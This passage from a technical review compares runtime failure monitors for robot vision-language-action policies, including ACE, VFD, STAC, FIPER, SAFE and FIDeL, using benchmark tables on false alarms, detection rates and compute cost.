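Action-chunk entropy (ACE), from the same 2025 study, needs only one batch of plans. For each future timestep, it divides the space around the gripper into small cells and counts how many of the sampled gripper positions fall into each. With *p* as the share of samples in a cell, the entropy for that timestep is

−Σ *p* log₂ *p*

summed over the occupied cells. The score combines these values over all timesteps in the chunk.

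If all 32 samples fall into one cell, the entropy is 0 bits. If 16 go left around the mug and 16 go right, it is 1 bit. If every sample falls into a different cell, it is 5 bits. Variance would indicate high uncertainty for the two routes around the mug because they are far apart, whereas entropy stays low at any distance as long as each route is well defined.

The result depends on the cell size. In 2025, the researchers set it as a fixed fraction of the range of actions in the calibration rollouts. In 2026, they used 3% of the range of the current samples along each axis, which worked better in their tests. Because these cells scale with the samples, shrinking the whole pattern of samples leaves the score unchanged. This version of ACE therefore cannot distinguish samples that agree to within a few millimetres from samples that form the same pattern over many centimetres.

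Variety in the demonstrations can also weaken ACE. If people performed the task in many different ways, the policy's samples scatter even in successful calibration rollouts. The threshold then rises, and the monitor catches fewer failures.

### VFD compares two copies of the policy

Velocity-field disagreement (VFD), the main proposal of the 2026 study, requires a second model, so the researchers fine-tune the same pretrained policy twice on the same demonstrations, in a different random order each time. The two copies should learn nearly the same behaviour where the demonstrations determine what to do, but may differ elsewhere. Disagreement between them therefore indicates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data.

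The method applies to policies such as SmolVLA, which use flow matching to turn random noise into an action chunk. At each small step, the network outputs a velocity for the unfinished chunk. VFD compares the copies along this path:

1. The acting policy samples some noise and moves it step by step towards an action chunk.
2. At four points on the path, the second copy receives the same unfinished chunk and the same observation, and computes its own velocity.
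3. The monitor squares the difference between the two velocities, gives more weight to later points, and adds up the results.
4. It averages the total over eight noise samples.

In symbols, with *o* as the observation and *x*ₛ as the unfinished chunk at flow time *s* (0 for pure noise, 1 for a finished chunk),

VFD = average over noise samples of Σ Δ*s* × *s* / (1 − *s*) × ‖*v*₁(*x*ₛ, *o*) − *v*₂(*x*ₛ, *o*)‖²

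Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the velocities from the two copies. The sum runs over the flow times *s* = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with a spacing Δ*s* of 0.2. The weights *s* / (1 − *s*) at these times are 0.25, 0.67, 1.5 and 4, so if the copies disagreed equally at all four times, the last would contribute 62% of the score.

The weights come from a theorem about the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Both copies start from the same noise distribution, so the divergence is zero at *s* = 0. Römer and colleagues prove that it then grows at a rate of *s* / (1 − *s*) times the mean squared difference in velocity. Integrating this rate from *s* = 0 to *s* = 1 gives the divergence between the two distributions of finished actions. The proof assumes exact, well-behaved velocity fields, so the score is an approximation for trained networks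 checked at four points.

Comparing velocities at the same point helps VFD avoid false alarms that other ensemble methods raise when several actions are valid. If both copies have learned that the arm may pass the mug on either side, they should give similar velocities for any given unfinished chunk, including one already heading left.

Some direct evidence suggests that VFD measures competence better than ACE. The researchers computed both scores at the start of LIBERO-Long tasks and checked whether high scores went with low success rates. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none, VFD reached 0.71 for SmolVLA and 0.44 for FastWAM, a world-action model with six billion parameters. ACE reached 0.31 for SmolVLA and −0.29 for FastWAM, which means that ACE scores tended to be higher on the tasks FastWAM did better.

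### Fewer false alarms under new lighting

Römer and colleagues applied the three monitors to the same 1,800 LIBERO-Plus rollouts as the novelty detectors, again with thresholds from unperturbed successes. Each cell gives TPR and then TNR:

| What changed | STAC | ACE | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 0.59 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.94 / 0.66 |
| Background | 0.58 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.94 / 0.60 |
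| Sensor noise | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.81 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.66 |
| Camera viewpoint | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.90 / 0.54 |
| Robot's starting pose | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.91 / 0.65 |
| Object layout | 0.63 / 0.77 | 0.65 / 0.84 | 0.86 / 0.77 |

For the changed lighting, where 40 of 100 rollouts fail, these rates translate into the following numbers of rollouts:

| Monitor | Warranted alarms | Needless alarms | Missed failures | Precision |
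|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND-OE | 40 | 43 | 0 | 48% |
| STAC | 24 | 13 | 16 | 65% |
| ACE | 34 | 19 | 6 | 64% |
| VFD | 38 | 20 | 2 | 65% |

Alarms from the three action-based monitors are about equally likely to be correct. The monitors differ mainly in how many failures they catch. VFD catches nearly as many as RND-OE, with less than half the needless alarms. If the policy improved to 95% success and the monitors' rates stayed the same, VFD would raise about 32 needless alarms per 100 rollouts, compared with 67 for RND-OE, but VFD's precision would still be only 13%.

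The false-alarm rates are also well above the 10% target. For VFD, they were higher under changed lighting (34%) and backgrounds (40%) than under changed object layouts (23%), even though only a layout change can alter the correct movements. Harmless visual changes therefore affect this monitor's score. The researchers' headline TNR for VFD is 81%, equivalent to a 19% false-alarm rate. It looks better partly because it includes Push-T, as do the novelty detectors' averages.

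One reason may be that the score does not account for how much error the task can tolerate. Suppose the two copies normally agree to within 1 millimetre about where to grasp a bowl, and under a new lamp they differ by 3 millimetres. The score can cross its threshold even though the gripper could be off by 10 millimetres and still pick up the bowl. Some alarms may also reflect real hesitation in rollouts that eventually succeeded.

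The lower false-alarm rates come with later alarms. On failed rollouts, VFD's alarms came on average after 32% of the longest rollout's duration, STAC's after 35% and ACE's after 44%, compared with 11% for RND-OE. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because a policy's actions may be normal until it begins to go wrong.

The comparison may favour VFD, the researchers' own method, because they scored each step separately, while STAC originally used running totals and ACE had worked best with a window of 45 steps. Like the novelty results, these figures come from a single threshold per task.

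### Missed failures on the real robot

With fruit and pans in the background of a real table, all three monitors raised few false alarms, but their detection rates were very different. TPR and then TNR:

| Task | STAC | ACE | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a bowl on a plate | 0.10 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.88 | 0.86 / 0.71 |
| Stack a bowl on three others | 0.00 / 0.85 | 0.38 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.99 |
| Put a Lego brick in a drawer and close it | 0.03 / 0.88 | 0.09 / 0.88 | 0.30 / 0.90 |
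| Mean of the three tasks | 0.04 / 0.83 | 0.22 / 0.85 | 0.60 / 0.87 |

STAC flagged 17% of the successful rollouts but only 4% of the failed ones, so a flagged rollout was less likely to fail than the average rollout. Its TNR of 0.83 is therefore not useful in this test. ACE did slightly better than chance.

VFD was much more useful. In 100 such rollouts, of which 44 fail, it would raise about 26 correct alarms and 7 false ones, a precision of 78%. RND-OE would raise 43 correct alarms and 34 false ones, a precision of 56%. But VFD would miss about 18 failures, while RND-OE would miss one.

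On the drawer task, VFD caught only 30% of the failures. The novelty detector logpZO caught 72%, with a TNR of 0.69, and had the higher balanced accuracy (0.71 compared with 0.60). The study does not analyse why. The brick is small and starts pressed onto a Lego plate, so the policy may often have planned a sensible movement, on which both copies could agree, and then failed to pull the brick free.

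The monitors also miss failures in familiar scenes. On Push-T, where the test scenes matched the training scenes, STAC caught 13% of failures, ACE 23% and VFD 38%. In the 2025 study, ACE caught 99% of failures on a version of Push-T, but it also flagged 57% of the successes. That test used a different policy, T-shapes of different sizes and a more sensitive type of threshold, so a monitor's detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing its threshold.

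### When the policy is confidently wrong

A policy's actions can be both stable and wrong. The network still produces an action in an unfamiliar situation, and nothing in its training ensures that this action will be hesitant or inconsistent.

Suppose a moved camera makes the policy reach 10 centimetres left of the bowl. All 32 sampled plans may lead to the same wrong spot, so ACE is low. The next batch continues the same movement, so STAC is low too. VFD can detect the error only if the two copies make different mistakes. Both started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same demonstrations, so they may have learned the same link between image and movement.

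In practice, the copies often disagree. VFD caught 90% of the failures under changed camera viewpoints in LIBERO-Plus, and STAC and ACE caught just over 70%. Many wrong reaches must therefore also have been unstable. On the real robot, the very low detection rates of STAC and ACE could mean the policy was steadily wrong, but the study doesn't test this.

Agia and colleagues designed their full system, Sentinel, with such cases in mind. They distinguish erratic failures from task-progression failures, in which the policy acts consistently but does not get closer to the goal. For example, a robot that stalls in place produces successive plans that agree perfectly. Sentinel therefore runs STAC alongside a vision-language model that analyzes video of the rollout. The model receives the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, and reasons about the robot's progress before classifying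 the rollout as normal or failing.

Together, the two monitors detected over 97% of the failures in the experiments, 18% more than either one alone. But the vision-language model was slow. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, about as long as some complete rollouts with fruit and pans. Agia and colleagues consider this acceptable because a stalling robot needs less urgent attention than one behaving erratically.

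Sentinel halts the robot if either monitor raises an alarm. Using both monitors catches more failures, but it also adds one monitor's false alarms to the other's. Agia and colleagues prove a statistical bound only for STAC, and only in familiar conditions.

### Requiring novelty and uncertainty together

FIPER, the complete method of the 2025 study, uses the opposite rule, raising an alarm only when RND-OE and ACE both exceed their thresholds at the same step. The rationale is that a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, and its actions can scatter for a while in a successful rollout, but the two together usually indicate failure. In familiar scenes, the combined false-alarm rate cannot exceed that of either monitor alone.

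Römer and colleagues tested this rule against the alternative of accepting either alarm, with three types of threshold. Averages over five tasks:

| Threshold | Both required: TPR | Both required: TNR | Either accepted: TPR | Either accepted: TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying, set separately for each timestep | 0.91 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Time-varying conformal band | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
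| Constant conformal threshold | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

With the most sensitive threshold, accepting either alarm flags 95% of the successful rollouts. Requiring both alarms reduces this to 35% and still catches 91% of the failures. The two conformal thresholds reduce false alarms further, to 13–16%, but miss many more failures.

Comparing FIPER with ACE alone shows more clearly what novelty contributes. ACE flagged 44% of the successful rollouts and FIPER 35%, and both caught 92% of the failures in the main results. Most of that improvement comes from the chair-pushing task, where the false-alarm rate fell from 40% to 7%, a difference of about four rollouts out of 13. In the three simulated tasks, which had hundreds of rollouts each, requiring novelty as well lowered the false-alarm rate by only one to three percentage points.

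Monitoring actions did not always reduce false alarms by much in these tests. The novelty detector logpZO flagged 16% of the successes and caught 55% of the failures. FIPER, which also looks at actions, did only slightly better with the same type of constant threshold, flagging 13% of the successes and catching 59% of the failures.

In these tests, the researchers varied only the objects and targets, not the lighting or background. Such changes, for instance to block sizes or a rope's starting position and twist, can alter the correct movements. The TNR of 0.65 also covers both changed and unchanged scenes, because between a quarter and a half of the simulated rollouts took place in familiar conditions.

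Under changed lighting, FIPER would probably behave much like ACE alone, because RND-OE would exceed its threshold in most rollouts, whether or not they succeeded. On LIBERO-Plus, ACE flagged 32% of the successes under changed lighting and RND-OE flagged 71%, so requiring both alarms could flag at most 32%. If the two alarms were independent, the rate would be about 23% (0.71 × 0.32). Requiring both could also catch at most 84% of the failures. The 2026 study tested RND-OE and ACE only separately on these rollouts, so the actual combined rates are unknown.

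Some of the excess false alarms from action-based monitors in the 2026 study may come from setting the thresholds only in unperturbed scenes. Zhang and colleagues calibrated their monitors on both normal and perturbed scenes, and these monitors stayed close to their 10% target on average over all kinds of change.

### What the extra computation costs

SmolVLA needs 170 milliseconds to generate one action chunk on an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card. Römer and colleagues measured how much time several versions of VFD add, and how accurate each was on the real-robot rollouts:

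| Compared with the acting policy | Points on the path | Noise samples | Balanced accuracy | Added time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three more copies | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms |
| One more copy (standard version) | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| One more copy | 1 | 8 | 0.72 | 49 ms |
| One more copy | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| The same policy with noise added to its weights | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 29 ms |

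In that experiment, the robot carried out 15 actions per chunk at 15 actions per second, so it needed a new chunk every second. On this hardware, the standard version fits easily within that second, and even three extra copies would fit. The versions that need less computation could matter more on a smaller onboard computer.

An extra copy also has to be trained. In a related experiment, 4,000 steps of fine-tuning took about 30 minutes on an RTX 4090, the previous generation of the same card. Adding noise to the weights avoids this training but lowers accuracy by about five points. The noise had to affect both the vision-language network and the part that generates actions, because adding it to the action part alone gave a balanced accuracy of at most 0.62.

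STAC and ACE need no second model, but they require a larger batch of samples, 32 chunks at a time in the LIBERO-Plus and real-robot tests. The study does not report how long this sampling takes. On the real robot, STAC's balanced accuracy was 0.43 and ACE's was 0.54, where 0.50 is chance. Even the version of VFD that needs the least computation did clearly better.

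## Can a monitor learn which visual changes matter?

Action-based monitors raise fewer false alarms than novelty detectors, but a small difference between two planned movements can still trigger an alarm even when either movement would complete the task. A monitor could avoid such alarms if its score depended on whether the task would succeed. Researchers have tried this by measuring how often the policy fails in new scenes, by training detectors on labelled successes and failures, and by asking a vision-language model whether a visible change could make the task fail.

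### Alarms based on task costs

Farid and colleagues ignore the images and look only at results. Their method raises an alarm when a policy does worse in a new set of environments than a guarantee from its training allows:

1. The researchers train the policy with PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that bounds how well a learned model will do on new cases of the same kind. This gives an upper bound *b* on the policy's expected cost in environments like the training ones. The bound is the average training cost plus a safety margin, and it holds with a chosen probability, such as 99%.
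2. The robot attempts the task in *n* new environments. Each attempt has a cost between 0 and 1, and the average is *c*.
3. If *c* exceeds *b*, the researchers calculate how likely such a high average would be if the new environments were no harder than the old ones. This probability, the p-value, is at most exp(−2*n*(*c* − *b*)²). They raise an alarm if it is small enough.

In their grasping experiment, a failed grasp cost 1, a successful one cost 0, and the bound was 0.10. If the p-value must be at most 5%, the formula requires the following numbers of attempts:

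| Share of grasps that fail in the new scene | Attempts needed for an alarm |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 30% | 38 |
| 20% | 150 |
| 10% or less | No alarm |

A new lamp that leaves the policy's failure rate unchanged therefore causes an alarm only by chance, however unfamiliar the images look. But the test is slow to detect moderate harm, and it cannot detect harm that stays below the bound. The same arithmetic would apply to a large pretrained policy if an engineer replaced the PAC-Bayes bound with one from ordinary test rollouts. If the policy failed in 5% of 200 familiar rollouts, a standard 99% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 16%, so a lighting change that tripled the failure rate to 15% would not count as evidence of a problem.

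Farid and colleagues trained the grasping policy on 500 simulated mugs and then gave it bowls. The test raised an alarm after four bowls in simulation and three on a real arm, and it raised none for mugs like those in training. When they spread the mugs over a wider area, the test raised an alarm starting at a range of 0.4 metres in simulation, but only at 0.5 metres, the widest range, on the real arm.

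The second experiment by Farid and colleagues, with a drone that flies between obstacles, includes the comparison most relevant to false alarms. They changed the number and placement of the obstacles but kept the policy's expected cost almost the same, then ran each detector on many sets of ten environments. Two standard detectors flagged 100% and 98.6% of the sets, and the cost-based test flagged 0.1%. The two standard detectors measure how strongly the policy prefers its chosen manoeuvre, so they aren't image-based novelty detectors. The harmless change was also geometric. The drone and the arm both used depth images, so the experiments did not test changes in colour or lighting, which Farid and colleagues give as their example of changes a detector should ignore.

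The cost-based test can also detect problems that do not appear in the image. When a fan blew on the real drone, the test raised an alarm at the highest wind speed tested, about 5 metres per second. The depth images did not show the wind, so a detector that relied on them or on the policy's response to them could not have detected it. But ten real flights through gaps narrower than those in training did not provide enough evidence for an alarm.

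The test's main drawback is that it cannot stop the first rollout in which the gripper misses the bowl, because that miss is part of its evidence. Farid and colleagues suggest predicting a rollout's outcome instead of waiting for it, but leave this to future work. Their guarantee also covers only one batch of environments at a time, so an operator who recalculated the p-value after every rollout would give the test many chances to raise a false alarm. The method is therefore better suited to deciding whether a policy still works in a changed room than whether to halt the current rollout.

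### Learning from successes and failures

A monitor that has to react during a rollout can instead learn from past outcomes. *SAFE* trains a small network, often called a probe, to output a failure score at each step from the features in a VLA's last layer, just before the VLA turns them into actions. The probe learns from complete rollouts labelled only as successes or failures. Training raises the scores throughout failed rollouts and lowers them throughout successful ones. The probe has one or two layers, trains in under a minute, and adds less than a millisecond per step.

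In the earlier two-number example, *u* described the bowl's position relative to the gripper and *v* the brightness of the scene. A simple probe might compute

score = *w*₁ × |*u*| + *w*₂ × *v*

and learn the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ from labelled rollouts. If brightness is unrelated to success in these rollouts, *w*₂ ends up near zero, and a new lamp hardly changes the score. A novelty detector has no such mechanism, because nothing in its training data indicates that *u* matters more than *v*. But if most of the labelled failures happened to occur in bright light, *w*₂ becomes large and positive. The probe then raises alarms under a bright lamp even when the robot is doing well.

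*SAFE* tests whether its probe works on tasks that were not used to train it. On LIBERO, the researchers held back three of ten tasks and trained on 210 rollouts of the other seven. On a real arm, they collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and again held back three. The table gives the AUROC for the simpler of the two SAFE probes and for two detectors adapted from novelty detection:

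| Policy and test | SAFE, training tasks | SAFE, held-out tasks | RND, held-out tasks | logpZO, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Reimplemented π0, SimplerEnv (simulated) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

SAFE's advantage over RND and logpZO depends on the policy. It is 20 points or more with OpenVLA, but both detectors do slightly better than SAFE with π0-FAST on LIBERO. The comparison also understates what outcome labels contribute, because *SAFE* gave both detectors a second network trained on failed rollouts. They therefore score how much more an input resembles the failures than the successes, which means they are not pure novelty detectors.

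On the real arm, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.64 on new tasks, so much of what it had learned was evidently specific to the training tasks. *SAFE* suggests that failures on the real tasks were too varied to share a pattern. In simulation, by contrast, π0-FAST usually failed in the same way, with unstable movements that carried the arm out of view.

On three of the five benchmarks, *SAFE* also raised false alarms on successful rollouts of held-out tasks more often than its target allowed. It sets its thresholds with conformal prediction on successful rollouts of the training tasks.

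None of these tests changes the lighting or background while keeping the task the same. A new task also brings new objects, movements and instructions, so the results don't show how the probe would respond to a visual change alone. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, the probe flagged 40% of the failures after the first timestep, before the robot could have made a visible mistake, which suggests that the starting scene can influence the score. The probe may have responded to real signs that the policy would fail, or only to tasks and layouts that had often led to failure in training. In the second case, a harmless change that resembled one of those layouts could cause a false alarm.

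*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of this approach. One is that *SAFE* labels every step of a failed rollout as a failure, even those long after the robot has dropped the object. Podolinsky and colleagues argue that a probe trained on these later steps learns to recognize a failed rollout rather than an approaching failure. They mark when each failure begins and train only on the steps before it, which improved early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative.

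They also choose a threshold to meet two targets, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of early detection. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of the runs for which their procedure could certify a threshold, compared with 0% to 21% for the other methods. This is a large improvement, but the target still failed in at least 14% of those runs. These tests again changed the task, and the guarantee assumes that calibration and deployment conditions match.

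Training the probe on outcome labels also requires failures, which Seligmann and colleagues point out are expensive and can be unsafe to collect. Collecting them takes longer as the policy improves. If a policy fails in 5% of rollouts, an engineer needs about 600 rollouts to collect 30 failures on one task, or ten hours at one rollout a minute. *SAFE* had this problem even in simulation and dropped a task on which the policy succeeded 98% of the time. To learn that a new lamp is harmless, the probe would also need labelled rollouts in which the lighting varied.

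### When a probe learns its test conditions

Mahato and Ren tested visual change more directly, by altering only the image and not the simulated scene or task. They trained a linear probe on OpenVLA's internal activations in rollouts where a black rectangle covered part of the image. They then applied the probe to rollouts with camera jitter, which shifts the image and fills the exposed edges with black. The probe's AUROC was 0.972 with the rectangle and 0.689 with jitter.

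These values measure something different from those in *SAFE*. The probe ranked timesteps within failed rollouts, so a high AUROC means that steps shortly before a logged failure scored higher than the rest, not that failed rollouts scored higher than successful ones. Under the occlusion condition, every step had an altered image, so the probe could not have reached 0.972 just by detecting the occlusion. But it could have learned how activations change before a failure when a black rectangle is present, and that pattern may not carry over to other visual changes.

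The higher figure is hard to interpret because the probe's training and test rollouts had the same tasks, starting states and random seed. The seed determined the perturbation at each timestep, so the rectangles probably matched too. A probe that had partly memorised the training rollouts would do well on near-copies of them. Under jitter, the starting states were still the same, but the policy saw different images and could move differently. The fall to 0.689 could therefore mean that the probe had relied on the occlusion, on memorised rollouts, or on both.

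Even 0.689 is not clear evidence that the probe recognises failure in general. Mahato and Ren note that the probe may respond to poor image quality or to progress through the task. Progress is a plausible cue because their software records the failure at the time limit if it detects no earlier mistake, so steps near the end of a rollout count as "shortly before failure" whatever the robot is doing. They recommend repeating the test with separate starting states, seeds and visual changes, and with failure times checked by hand.

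The same probe raised 3.32 warnings per rollout on unaltered images, so a probe that ranks well can still interrupt often. The researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from those rollouts, so about 5% of the timesteps exceeded it by design. Two consecutive high scores started a warning that lasted three steps, followed by a five-step pause. Because the researchers counted warnings on the same rollouts they used to set the threshold, the figure does not measure how often the probe would interrupt new rollouts.

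Mahato and Ren could have used the colour-shift condition to measure a false-alarm rate, because the policy never failed there and every warning would have been false. But they report warning counts only for unaltered and occluded images. They also do not explain why the policy succeeded 100 times with altered colours and only 57 times with normal ones, a difference too large to be due to chance. Either the colour change helped the policy, or the two conditions differed in some other way, such as how the software recorded failures.

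### Asking a vision-language model what has changed

People can often tell at a glance that a new object on the table doesn't matter. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents FIDeL, a two-stage monitor that uses a vision-language model to make this judgement. The model takes images and text as input and produces text.

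The first stage is a novelty detector. A pretrained image network divides each frame of the successful demonstrations into patches and computes features for each patch. FIDeL stores how these features normally look at each moment of the task. During a rollout, it finds the stored moment that best matches the current image and measures how far each patch deviates from it. If enough patches exceed their conformal thresholds, the second stage begins. The vision-language model, Qwen 2.5 with seven billion parameters, receives four inputs:

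- a written description of the task
- the matching frame from a demonstration
- the current image
- a heatmap of the most unusual areas

It then has to describe the anomaly and classify it as benign or as a failure. In one test, the heatmap highlighted a person walking past in the background, which was a benign anomaly. In another, it highlighted a spilled cup, which was a failure.

Rolland and colleagues tested the system on ten tasks in which people controlled the robot and on a soldering task that a learned policy carried out by itself. They labelled the data twice, once for anything unusual and once for failures only. On the soldering task, the detector's TNR was 23 percentage points lower with the failure-only labels, because flagging a harmless anomaly now counted as a false alarm. The complete system, which includes the vision-language model, reached a TPR of 85.8% and a TNR of 74.8%.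 The paper doesn't give the TNR just before the vision-language model is applied, so it is unclear what share of the false alarms the model removed.

A TNR of 74.8% still means the system flagged about a quarter of the observations that showed no failure. These rates apply to single observations, so they are not comparable with the earlier rates for RND-OE, ACE and VFD, which apply to whole rollouts. If one flagged observation is enough to halt the robot, a false-alarm rate of 25% per observation could interrupt nearly every successful rollout, although the errors probably cluster because consecutive frames look alike.

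The second stage also adds errors. In an example from the soldering task, the vision-language model removed several false alarms but also dismissed a few observations that showed a failure. It cannot catch failures that the novelty detector misses, because it never receives images that the detector classifies as normal.

Its verdict is also weak evidence of whether a particular policy can handle a change. Under changed lighting on LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA had a success rate of 4% and OpenVLA-OFT had 86%. At the start of a rollout, a vision-language model would get the same view of a dimly lit table for both policies and would presumably classify the lighting as benign. That would be wrong for nearly all OpenVLA rollouts, though right for most OpenVLA-OFT rollouts. FIDeL could still detect the failure once the arm had visibly missed the object, but it would not have predicted it.

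The benign anomalies Rolland and colleagues describe are mostly local, such as stray screws on the work surface or an unknown object. But a new lamp would alter patches all over the image, so the heatmap would be less useful for showing the model where to look, and a slipped grip could be hard to find among the other changes. FIDeL lets engineers exclude parts of the image that never matter, which would help with people in the background but not with light on the object itself.

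Speed could also be a problem when a visual change lasts, because the novelty detector would flag one frame after another and each flag would call the vision-language model again. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that the model takes a lot of computation and that many false alarms would slow the system down, but they don't give the delay in seconds. In Sentinel, which also uses a vision-language model, GPT-4o needed 14 seconds per response. Qwen 2.5 in this version is probably much smaller and may be faster. An engineer could also reduce repeated calls by storing a verdict such as "the lamp has changed" and reusing it, but the system might then miss a new problem under the same lamp.

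### Training and calibrating on varied scenes

Engineers can also expose the monitor to more kinds of harmless change in advance. Rolland and colleagues say their detector flags harmless changes partly because the demonstrations lack variety. Varying the training data works differently from varying the calibration data, so the choice between them matters.

In the two-number example, recalibrating under the new lamp raised the threshold from 10.6 to about 44, and the detector then missed most of the scores from an arm that had drifted off course. Suppose the engineer instead trains the detector on many lamps, so that brightness varies with a standard deviation of 4 instead of 1. A detector that divides each deviation by its normal spread now computes

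*s* = *u*² + (*v* / 4)²

The lamp that used to add 16 to the mean score now adds only 1, and the threshold can stay close to 10.6. An arm off course by 3 still adds 9, so the detector is as sensitive to position as before. This works only if the policy succeeds under those lamps. If the engineer includes lighting in which the policy usually fails, a novelty detector learns to treat that lighting as normal too.

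The best evidence on calibration with varied visual changes is still the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Their monitors stayed near the 10% false-alarm target on average across the mixture of changes used for calibration. That average may not hold if the mixture changes. For example, a monitor might flag 2% of successful rollouts under each of four kinds of change and 42% under a fifth. If all five are equally common among successful rollouts, the false-alarm rate is 10%. If the fifth kind later makes up half of them, the rate rises to 22%, even though the calibration data included every kind of change.

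A detector trained on many lamps can still raise alarms for changes outside its training range. A light three times as far from the centre as the new lamp would add about 9 to the score, as much as the drifting arm does. Varied lamps would not help with something that stayed fixed in training, such as the camera's position. A combination can also fall outside the range even when each part is familiar. If the data include dim light over a plain table and bright light over a patterned cloth, dim light over the patterned cloth may still produce unfamiliar features. The policy may also struggle with such a combination, as OpenVLA-OFT did with paired changes, so an alarm there is not necessarily false.

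## Do robust policies make novelty alarms unnecessary?

Varied training data can stop a detector from reacting to many harmless changes, but some changes will still be new to it, and an engineer has to decide whether the robot should halt for those. Several researchers argue that novelty alone is a poor reason to stop a capable policy. But in changed scenes, novelty detectors caught almost all failures and raised alarms much earlier than action-based monitors.

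### The case against halting on novelty

Römer and colleagues write in their 2026 study that, for modern generalist policies, a shift in the input is "not, by itself, a reliable indicator of impending failure". Such policies can handle only some unfamiliar scenes, and a novelty score doesn't show whether the robot is in one of them. In their 2025 study, they also write that what happens next depends on the robot's actions, so a monitor that uses only observations can miss early signs of trouble.

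Zhang and colleagues argue that help is most valuable near a policy's "competence boundary", the limit of what it can handle, because a takeover there prevents a failure and records a situation the policy still has to learn. By this reasoning, a takeover is worth less in an unfamiliar scene that the policy can handle. In their garment-folding experiment, retraining on 12 expert recoveries prompted by their own monitor raised the success rate from 30% to 98.3%. The rate reached 55.0% when a skilled person decided when to step in, and 81.7% with a trigger based on training loss, though that trigger ran on a different policy. The experiment supports well-timed takeovers, but it doesn't show how a novelty trigger would compare, because none of the triggers measured visual novelty.

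Halting on novelty becomes harder to justify as policies improve, because an alarm that was correct when the old policy failed in a scene becomes false once a better policy succeeds there. This applies only to changes the policy has learned to tolerate. A policy that works under a new lamp may still fail when the camera moves.

### Early alarms that miss few failures

When Römer and colleagues tested the monitors on LIBERO-Plus, the two novelty detectors, RND-OE and logpZO, each caught 99% of failures on average, compared with 92% for VFD, 75% for ACE and 65% for STAC. They also detected failures sooner. For the failures each monitor flagged, the alarm came on average after 11% of the length of the longest rollout for RND-OE and 13% for logpZO, compared with 32% for VFD, the fastest action-based monitor. If the longest rollout lasts 520 timesteps, that is about step 57 for RND-OE and step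 166 for VFD.

The gap was wider on the real robot, where the detection time was 0.16 for RND-OE and 0.51 for VFD. With a longest rollout of 33 seconds, RND-OE would raise an alarm after about 5 seconds and VFD after about 17. The extra 12 seconds could help an operator who has to put down other work to respond.

But a monitor that halts every rollout at the first step has a detection time of zero and misses no failures. Römer and colleagues warn of this and rank detection times only among monitors whose TPR and TNR are both at least 0.40. That rule excludes both novelty detectors for changes in lighting, background, sensor noise and camera viewpoint, the four families that alter only the image. The detectors still qualify for changed starting poses and object layouts, where they warn first. The evidence that they warn earlier is therefore strongest for changes that can also alter the correct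 movements.

A measure called timestep-wise accuracy combines speed and false alarms. Each flagged failure counts as 1 minus its detection time, and each missed failure counts as 0. The average over all failures is then averaged with the TNR. Halting every rollout at once scores 0.50, and so does never halting. Each cell below gives detection time and then timestep-wise accuracy:

| What changed | RND-OE | logpZO | VFD |
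|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 0.18 / 0.55 | 0.17 / 0.55 | 0.37 / 0.63 |
| Background | 0.12 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.61 | 0.32 / 0.62 |
| Sensor noise | 0.07 / 0.63 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.30 / 0.67 |
| Camera viewpoint | 0.08 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.58 | 0.37 / 0.56 |
| Robot's starting pose | 0.07 / 0.69 | 0.11 / 0.68 | 0.22 / 0.68 |
| Object layout | 0.26 / 0.58 | 0.28 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.62 |
| New objects on a real table | 0.16 / 0.61 | 0.14 / 0.64 | 0.51 / 0.58 |

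Under changed lighting, the novelty detectors did only slightly better than a monitor that always halts. On the real table, they did better than VFD, which missed 40% of the failures and caught the rest late. The differences of one or two points elsewhere in the results are too small to interpret.

This measure may overvalue early alarms. Suppose a robot drops its bowl 60% of the way through a rollout. Alarms at 11% and 32% both come in time, but the earlier one scores higher. The study reports when alarms came but not how long before the failure became unavoidable, which is what matters for an intervention.

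The high detection rate also depends on the scene having changed. On Push-T, where the test scenes matched the training scenes, RND-OE caught only 15% of the failures. An operator who relied on it alone would have little protection against a slipped grip in an unchanged scene.

### Harm in rollouts that succeed

These comparisons count an alarm as false whenever the robot finishes its task, even if it knocks over a glass while placing the bowl on the plate. The safety benchmark *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) gives several examples of successful but unsafe rollouts. In one, from a LIBERO task, the contact force spikes and returns to normal within a single control step. In another, the robot displaces an object unrelated to the task, and it stays displaced until the end.

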